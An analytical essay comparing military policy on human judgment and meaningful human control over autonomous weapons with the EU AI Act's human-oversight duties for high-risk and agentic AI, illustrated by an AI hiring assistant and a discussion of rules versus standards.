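# What military rules on human responsibility for autonomous weapons teach about human oversight of general-purpose AI

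## What have militaries promised about human responsibility, and why does it matter for civilian AI?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what people must still know, decide and answer for when they use one. This debate has produced definitions, review procedures, two competing formulas for the human role and a long disagreement about what those formulas require. Lawmakers and companies now face similar questions about general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Much of the military debate is relevant to the rules that governments are now writing for civilian AI.

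### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

States have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for the US Congress. Discussions often start from the definitions in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the US military first issued in November 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and much less by how advanced the technology is. Commentators describe the same categories by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

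With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department calls such weapons semi-autonomous. With a "fire and forget" missile, a common example, a person picks the target and launches, and the missile steers itself there. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target. That choice has to be fairly specific. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but a missile sent to hit any tank of a given model would not count as semi-autonomous.

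With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Warships carry guns of this kind, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which can track and fire at incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim. The Department calls these weapons "operator-supervised" and requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive still counts them as autonomous weapons because the machine picks the target, even though the operator can override it.

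When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon's choice of targets after activation. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of Russia's V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence says can find and select its own targets. Ukraine is describing an enemy's weapon, and outsiders have little means of checking the claim. US policy does not prohibit such weapons. Senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any, but they have said it may have to if its competitors do.

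Terms such as "human in the loop" are less exact than they sound. An operator in the loop of a fire-and-forget missile makes one decision, before launch, and may be unable to reverse it. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. For those, the Department relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that when the seeker switches on, only the selected target will be in its view, so the operator's choice depends partly on a prediction. In civilian settings, "human in the loop" often means that somebody approves each action just before it happens, which is stricter than the military category requires.

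The directive, the best-known military policy on autonomy, does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. This matters for any comparison because the exclusions include programs that break into computer networks on their own, which are arguably the closest military counterpart to civilian AI agents.

### Distinction and proportionality

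International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs the use of every weapon, autonomous or not. Two of its duties recur throughout the debate.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from fighters and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

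These duties require different kinds of thinking. Distinction partly requires recognition, and a good sensor can help tell a tank from a bus, though it is less reliable at recognizing a fighter who is trying to surrender. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against a military advantage, and the size of that advantage depends on the commander's wider plan, which the weapon's sensors cannot detect. For example, destroying a bridge may give a large advantage on the morning of an offensive and almost none a week later.

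Governments disagree about autonomous weapons. In a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and tracking can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban, partly because they doubt that such weapons can comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. The US argument is about accuracy, and even a very accurate weapon does not settle who judged whether an attack was proportionate, or on what information.

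Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain types of weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) took over the work in 2017. The group's draft, the "rolling text" of CCW GGE LAWS (2025), restates existing law, under which states may not direct these weapons at civilians and may use them only in line with distinction, proportionality and the duty to take precautions in attack. These duties bind states and individuals. A weapon cannot break the law or stand trial, so the debate keeps returning to what the people around it must do.

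### The two formulas

The US formula came first, in a 2012 Pentagon directive. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the guidelines were meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". In the 2023 version, that term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The main safeguard is a requirement that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

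American officials chose the word "appropriate" for its flexibility. In another white paper of 2018, the US government explained that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment here means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so it does not require a person at the controls. A commander who sends a supervised gun to protect a particular harbour on a particular night may have exercised this judgment before the gun fires.

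Alongside this design rule, the Department requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Under its ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, Department personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. The principles also commit the Department to building systems that people can disengage or deactivate when the systems behave in unintended ways. These commitments are internal policy, which the Department can revise. In cases of urgent military need, it can also waive the policy's special senior-level review.

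Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the reissued directive for repeating the 2012 wording, which does not make clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. It also noted that the Department had replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that this change was unintentional. The complaint about ambiguity is more serious, and the US government partly concedes it by calling the term flexible. The government argues that any fixed level would be wrong for some weapon. That may well be true, but outsiders still cannot tell when a commander has exercised too little judgment.

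The British nongovernmental organisation Article 36 put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, calling for such control over individual attacks. This requires people to have enough information, time and power over a weapon's use for the decision to really be theirs. Advocates have since worked out detailed criteria. In a statement to the expert group in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign coalition, argued that meaningful responsibility is possible only where there is meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still used the phrase in November 2026, in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which urges states to act now to preserve such control.

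Under both formulas, a machine can do much of the work and a person remains answerable. The formulas differ on when a person must be involved and how much involvement is enough. A Pentagon lawyer can argue that people exercised the necessary judgment during planning, testing and training, well before an attack. A supporter of meaningful human control will want to know what the person answerable for a particular attack understood about it, and whether that person could still have stopped it.

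Diplomats have tried to combine the two formulas. The rolling text of December 2025 contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which draws on both. Delegates also negotiated the order of the words. In a United Nations transcript of an expert group session, the Greek delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted a new version, "control and human judgment", because it still made clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. So states that accept the same words may still disagree about whether the words oblige them to do anything new.

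### Geneva and Washington in 2026

The member states of the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide how to follow up on the experts' work. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

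Russia used that power for most of the week. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on other press reports, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, prevented formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, while France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under international humanitarian law, and that a group of government experts would report back in 2028.

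The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a separate process outside the convention, where one government could not hold up the rest.

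The American policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that. The stated aim is to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 no revised directive appears to be public, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of a revision even if it isn't published.

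The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules for autonomous weapons. The article also describes a related dispute over commercial AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March. In the June memorandum, the White House then told national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

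### General-purpose AI and the European timetable

The models in that dispute are general-purpose AI models. Unlike most earlier software, which had one job, a general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write a program, answer a patient's question or sort job applications. Other companies can also build it into products its developer never planned. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier AI.

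An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. Someone who asks an agent to book a business trip sets the goal, and the agent chooses the sites, compares the fares and fills in the forms. The loop vocabulary applies fairly easily to agents. The agent may have to ask before each payment, it may pay while the traveller watches, ready to stop it, or it may work overnight with nobody watching. But unlike a missile operator, the user has often not specified precisely what the agent may act upon.

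The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that uses the tool is a deployer. If the firm built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company is a third party involved in the system.

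Among the systems it permits, the Act sets its strictest duties for those with "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety functions in certain products. One of these duties is human oversight, which under Article 14 means that people must be able to monitor, understand, override and stop the system. The article covers a system built on a general-purpose model for a high-risk use, but not the model itself. The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not directly govern the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

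These duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026 and those for AI built into products a year later, but in June 2026 the Parliament adopted an amendment that postpones both so that the necessary technical standards and support measures can be ready first. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), an official summary, gives the new dates:

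- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems;
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products as safety components, where EU product-safety law already covers the product.

The amendment was in force by late July, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Orrick adds that stand-alone systems already on the market before the first deadline, December 2027, will come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment tool for years without the oversight article ever applying to it.

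### Problems common to both fields

Four difficulties arise with both missile batteries and office AI agents. The most familiar is nominal oversight, in which a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. The Department of Defense tries to prevent this through training and controls that operators can readily understand, including clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A recruiter who has to confirm several hundred automated rankings in an afternoon may have neither the training nor such controls, and the recruiter's signature under each ranking will not show whether they read it.

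Speed makes this worse. The Department exempts some supervised weapons from its special senior-level review, including those that defend bases and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", where a crew could hardly approve each shot. Software agents can also take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one, often without an emergency to justify the speed.

Opacity is a separate obstacle, because more time does not help a supervisor who cannot find out why the system acted as it did. The directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This standard is hard for large AI models to meet because their behaviour arises from billions of numerical values that nobody set by hand.

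Responsibility is also divided among many people. A weapon involves designers, testers, the officials who approve it, commanders and operators, while a civilian system involves a model developer, a provider, a deployer and a user. Each may act reasonably on what they know and still contribute to harm. Lawyers and philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The rolling text includes the principle that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, which rules out blaming the weapon but does not settle which of the people involved should be held responsible.

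## How do the criteria for meaningful human control compare with the EU AI Act's oversight article?

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify what would satisfy it. Between 2015 and 2018, three pairs of authors tried to define criteria. Two pairs wrote for diplomats and defence officials, and the third wrote for philosophers and engineers. European lawmakers later set their own conditions for human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act, with products such as recruitment software in mind. The two sets of conditions overlap a good deal, but differ mainly in who answers for the result and which systems they cover.

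### Three accounts of meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Horowitz and Scharre (2015) began with how armed forces already use weapons. They objected to a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They pointed out that commanders have lacked this since at least the invention of the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers for information, and a computer steers the missile after launch, yet Horowitz and Scharre count this pilot as in control. They contrast the pilot with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, with no information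 about the situation or the consequences.

From comparisons of this kind they derived three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

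Under this account, no single person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot may rely on the lawyers and planners who approved a fixed target, and each of them is responsible for their own part. The account also doesn't require the power to call off an attack after launch, since people have always used weapons they couldn't call back, such as thrown rocks.

Roff and Moyes (2016) made a similar point in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for that year's expert meeting in Geneva. They argued that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. They listed four elements that do contribute to control.

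The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine, so designers must provide guidance on where the machine may be used. Reliability includes failing gracefully. Transparency means that an operator can question the system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions, through an interface designed for a practical user rather than "an ideal user in a lab".

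The user should also have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. A person has to start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and someone or something must be able to intervene in time, which may mean within picoseconds or days depending on the technology. For systems faster than any human, Roff and Moyes allow another machine to intervene. The last element is accountability to a certain standard. Identifiable people should know beforehand that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do, and the organisations that produce the system should be accountable for it too.

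Roff and Moyes apply these elements to each individual attack. A general does not control the attacks within a campaign just by approving it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They concede that the law does not define exactly where one attack ends and another begins.

A more abstract account comes from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended both conditions to processes that include a machine. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

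Tracking requires that a system respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. To explain what responding means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a pair of conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks this fact if:

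- it would report children if children were there; and
- it would not report children if there were none.

A good record on past cases does not establish tracking, because the conditionals also cover situations that have not arisen. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system under meaningful human control must follow the right facts and change its behaviour when those facts change what the responsible people have reason to do. The authors accept that somebody has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for probabilistic systems.

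Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Each group meets only half of the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap even though no one intended any misuse.

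Neither condition guarantees a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, and satisfying them is what makes the commander clearly culpable.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from the system's intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures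 for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 describes the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking;
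- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A fifth paragraph adds a fixed double check for one use, remote biometric identification.

Under Article 26, a company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If a stand-alone system on the Act's high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that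 the system is being used. Otherwise the deployer may organise its staff and resources for oversight as it sees fit.

Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, compares the Act with the weapons debate and reports two criticisms by other legal scholars. Laux objects that the Act gives providers procedures to follow but little guidance on whether the resulting oversight is effective. Enqvist is concerned that providers have considerable freedom to decide which circumstances should trigger oversight. Kowalczewska regards the oversight article as a solid starting point that more specific rules could improve. She also notes that the military debate puts more weight on the user, especially the commander, and less on the maker than the Act does.

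### Where the two sides differ

| | Accounts of meaningful human control | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Outcome sought, technology and context (Roff and Moyes); enough to ensure lawfulness (Horowitz and Scharre) | The system's capacities and limitations; means of interpreting its output |
| Understanding | One person grasps both the system's effects and their own responsibility (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Overseers can understand the system and remain aware of automation bias |
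| Timing | A person acts while the information is still relevant; someone or something can intervene in time (Roff and Moyes) | Oversight while the system is in use; no minimum time for a review |
| Power to stop | Intervention by a person or another system (Roff and Moyes); no power of recall needed after launch (Horowitz and Scharre) | Power to override or reverse an output and to halt the system safely |
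| Competence | Trained operators and a tested weapon (Horowitz and Scharre) | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Answerability | Identifiable people who know they will face consequences (Roff and Moyes) | Duties on provider and deployer; no named person answers for the result |

Article 14 is more specific on several points. It names automation bias, especially for systems that recommend decisions to people, whereas Roff and Moyes mention only in passing the bias that over-confidence can produce. It also distinguishes the power to reject one output from the power to stop the whole system. Article 26 adds that overseers need authority as well as training, since a junior recruiter may see that a ranking is wrong but not be allowed to depart from it.

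The Act is less thorough on answerability. Article 14 requires the provider to equip an overseer to understand, doubt and stop the system, but neither this article nor Article 26 settles who answers for the resulting decision. Authorities can fine the provider and the deployer for breaching their legal duties, but both could comply fully with the two articles without employing anyone who satisfies the tracing condition.

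There is a case for this restraint, because a rule that made the overseer personally answerable could turn a recruiter into a scapegoat for a design fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who share part of this worry, argue that holding people responsible when they lacked knowledge and control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. It would therefore make sense to add personal answerability to the Act only for people who have that knowledge and control.

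The Act also does not specify which unit of decision a human must oversee. Roff and Moyes attach control to the individual attack, so a commander at least knows how often a human has to decide. Under Article 14, a recruiter could oversee each applicant, each shortlist or the tool's performance over a year. All three could count as oversight while the system is in use, but they require very different amounts of work.

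### General-purpose models and the agents built on them

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, requires developers to document their models and pass information to the companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce those risks. But nothing in the chapter requires that a person be able to monitor a model at work, override it or stop it. This omission makes some sense, because the right kind of oversight depends on what people use the model for, which the developer often cannot know.

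The Act can require a human overseer for one agent but not for another built on the same model with similar freedom to act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the Act does not define an agent. When an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model under Chapter V and the agent separately as an AI system. The high-risk rules, which include human oversight, apply to the agent only if its use is high-risk. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk. One that writes code and deploys it to a test environment usually is not. Nor is a customer service agent that issues refunds, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. The Act mainly imposes transparency duties on the coding and customer service agents, though other EU laws may apply.

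Where Article 14 does apply, agents make it harder to satisfy. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the models of oversight behind it assume identifiable points at which a person can step in. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses the benefit of delegating. If she only reviews overall patterns occasionally, she may find a problem after it has done harm. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for referring matters back to her before the agent starts, and revise them after inspecting what it did. In terms of tracking, the agent would then respond to her standing commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, as well as to its immediate task. Baum and colleagues believe this arguably satisfies Article 14, but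 the article's wording does not settle whether it does.

Technical standards may eventually supply more detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. Once the European Commission has accepted such a standard and published a reference to it, providers that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. Of the main standards in the series, only the one on quality management had completed that stage.

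To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC have allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, with the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target. If they meet that target, providers of stand-alone systems will have about a year to apply the standard before their high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The Future Society, a nonprofit, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the standards in preparation would probably not fully address the risks that agents pose. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not published any guidance specifically on agents either.

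### A hiring assistant under both sets of criteria

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for an accounting job and uses an AI assistant to rank them. A software firm sells the assistant, which is built on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to study a system of this kind. The system extracts information from the CVs and the job description, converts both into numbers, scores how well each applicant fits, and produces a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision.

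Under Article 14, the software firm would have to design the assistant so that people can oversee it. The firm might, for instance, tell the employer that the assistant handles unusual CV layouts poorly, explain what a score means and warn recruiters about automation bias. Recruiters would need to be able to advance an applicant the assistant ranked low, and to stop the assistant if it malfunctioned. The employer would have to choose recruiters with the training and authority to do these things, and tell applicants about the assistant. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the assistant's role in the decision.

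The software firm is responsible for making the assistant comply, but it may struggle to do so because the model's developer holds much of the technical information it needs. According to Punzi and colleagues, a firm in this position cannot gather the evidence of compliance, which makes it hard for the employer to oversee the system meaningfully, and the applicants bear the consequences.

The military criteria draw attention to the applicants who are not shortlisted. If the assistant shortlists 15 applicants and the recruiter reads only those files, nobody has made an informed decision about the other 385. In those 385 cases, the recruiter is close to Horowitz and Scharre's person with the light bulb. Their lawfulness test would require the recruiter to have enough information to rule out unlawful discrimination, which a list of scores does not provide. Under Roff and Moyes's criteria, the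 recruiter should also know how this pool of applicants differs from those on which the firm tested the tool. Intervention would be timely only before the rejections go out, which matters a great deal if the assistant is an agent that sends the emails itself.

An auditor can test for tracking by submitting altered copies of the same CV to the assistant. The applicant's rank should rise if relevant experience is added, fall if it is removed, and stay the same if only her name changes. Close agreement with past hiring decisions is not enough to show tracking, because the assistant may have learned an irrelevant cue, such as attendance at a particular university, that is equivalent to the snow in the background.

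Tracing is harder to satisfy. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a scenario from Baum and others in which Herbert, a personnel executive, uses an opaque hiring system that is biased against Black female applicants. The system recommends rejecting one of them, April, and Herbert rejects her. The system is accredited, and he justifiably believes that it has no such bias, so he does not know that he is discriminating against her. On the analysis Kozlovski presents, Herbert is not directly to blame, cannot explain why the system marked April down, and has not expressed his own values in the decision.

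The AI Act might help April in other ways. Arguably, a provider that fails to disclose a bias has not enabled Herbert to understand the system's limitations, and separate rules require providers to examine their data for bias. But if the software firm looked carefully and still missed the bias, Herbert would have the training, the warnings and the override button, but no reason to press the button. The model's developer may understand the model but not how employers use it. The firm understands its product better but regards hiring decisions as the employer's business. Herbert accepts that the decision is his but does not understand the tool. This is the case of the programmers and the commanders with a third party added, and again nobody satisfies the tracing condition. An employer could check for this problem before buying the assistant by naming the person who will answer for rejections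 and finding out whether that person can explain how the tool fails.

### Is meaningful human control too vague to test?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to resolve the issue. They proposed three components for it but left open whether it was the right concept. In a statement to the UN weapons meeting a month later, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether states should adopt it.

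The philosophical version also leaves questions open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should track, and they accept that people may disagree about this. Kozlovski observes that the framework is deliberately vague about what it means to understand a system. Understanding might require only knowing how the system usually behaves, or it might require expert knowledge of its inner workings.

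Kozlovski also raises the deeper difficulty that reasons often fail to single out a best choice. One applicant may have more experience and another better references, so either would be a reasonable hire, though they are not exactly equal. If an assistant ranks them seventh and eighth, the reasons don't support that order, and no audit could establish which order was right. As one possible remedy, he suggests that systems detect such cases and refer them to a person.

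Roff and Moyes reply to the general charge of vagueness by saying that "meaningful" only indicates that policymakers still have to work out what form of control is necessary. People can already use the four elements to assess a technology, even if the decision about how much is sufficient will be political. They add that existing law is not much more definite. Autonomous weapons could stretch the legal meaning of "attack" to cover strikes on scattered targets over a long period, and requiring only compliance with the law would then mean little.

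This reply is fairly convincing about the content of the criteria. An auditor can submit altered CVs, question an overseer about a tool's known failures, or measure how long recruiters spend on each file. But the pass mark is still unsettled, and the AI Act has the same problem with words such as "effectively" and "proportionate". The EU uses the phrase "meaningful human control" despite this uncertainty. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), the European Defence Fund makes such control over lethal decisions a binding condition of funding, so its officials have to decide whether a project meets it.

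In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" implies close management of a machine with little autonomy, so the term fits poorly as machines take on more complex tasks. Their alternative is modelled on mission command, in which leaders state the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and leave subordinates to decide how to proceed. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control concerns the execution of orders. Their proposal therefore centres on answerability, where Article 14 is weakest, and it describes fairly well what people do when they give an AI agent a goal and some limits.

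However, mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of its principles. Baum and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they understand why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation, but talking to an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. The new term would not make testing easier either. An inspector would still need to find out what the commander understood about the machine and whether its behaviour followed the commander's intent, which tracing and tracking already require.

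## Should the law ask for good judgment or for a fixed human approval?

Lawmakers can write a duty of human oversight as a standard or a rule. A standard describes the quality of conduct the law expects, such as "appropriate" judgment or "effective" oversight, and leaves someone to decide later whether a person met it. A rule fixes the conduct in advance, for example by requiring a doctor to approve every refusal of treatment. Traffic law uses both, with a ban on dangerous driving as a standard and a speed limit as a rule.

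### What each form costs

In his influential paper *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court or inspector does it for a standard afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply. They give people certainty, but they also prohibit some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones, because nobody can foresee every case. Kaplow concluded that a rule is worth the drafting effort when the same situation comes up often.

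That conclusion does not fully apply to human approval. A speed limit takes little of a driver's attention, but a rule that a person must approve each act takes some attention every time. The more often the act occurs, the more attention the rule requires and the more likely approval is to become routine.

Organisations can evade both a standard and a rule. Under a standard, they can call whatever they did appropriate, and without records nobody can show otherwise. Under a rule, they can have a clerk click "approve" on every item, or describe the act so that the rule doesn't cover it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) shows that whether a person counts as a "human in the loop" depends on how the process is described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but merely on the loop if the process is only keeping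 a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, adds that the phrase sets no threshold for the quality of the person's involvement. An approval rule therefore has to define both the act and what counts as approving it.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase does not specify how much a commander must know, how recent the information must be, or how many attacks one decision may cover. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who reads the standard as one a commander can meet by judging the conditions in an area and choosing to send the weapon there, even if it then acts alone. On that reading, one decision could cover every target the weapon finds during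 a mission.

The directive does add firmer requirements. The Department of Defense requires controls that show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department thus applies a fixed rule to fielding decisions, which are rare and slow, and a standard to decisions about use, which may be frequent and fast.

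Defenders of the standard wanted it to last. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control and was later responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon, told the news site NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters meant the directive to adapt to new technologies. In the same article, Republican senator Mike Rounds warned that a policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. Another reason for the standard is the variety of weapons, which the US government stressed in 2018. A duty to approve every shot would disable a ship's defensive gun. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying "I don't think that's possible anymore" about keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

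The same flexibility lets officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop. In an interview with Small Wars Journal (2026), an expert named Tsotniashvili objected that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

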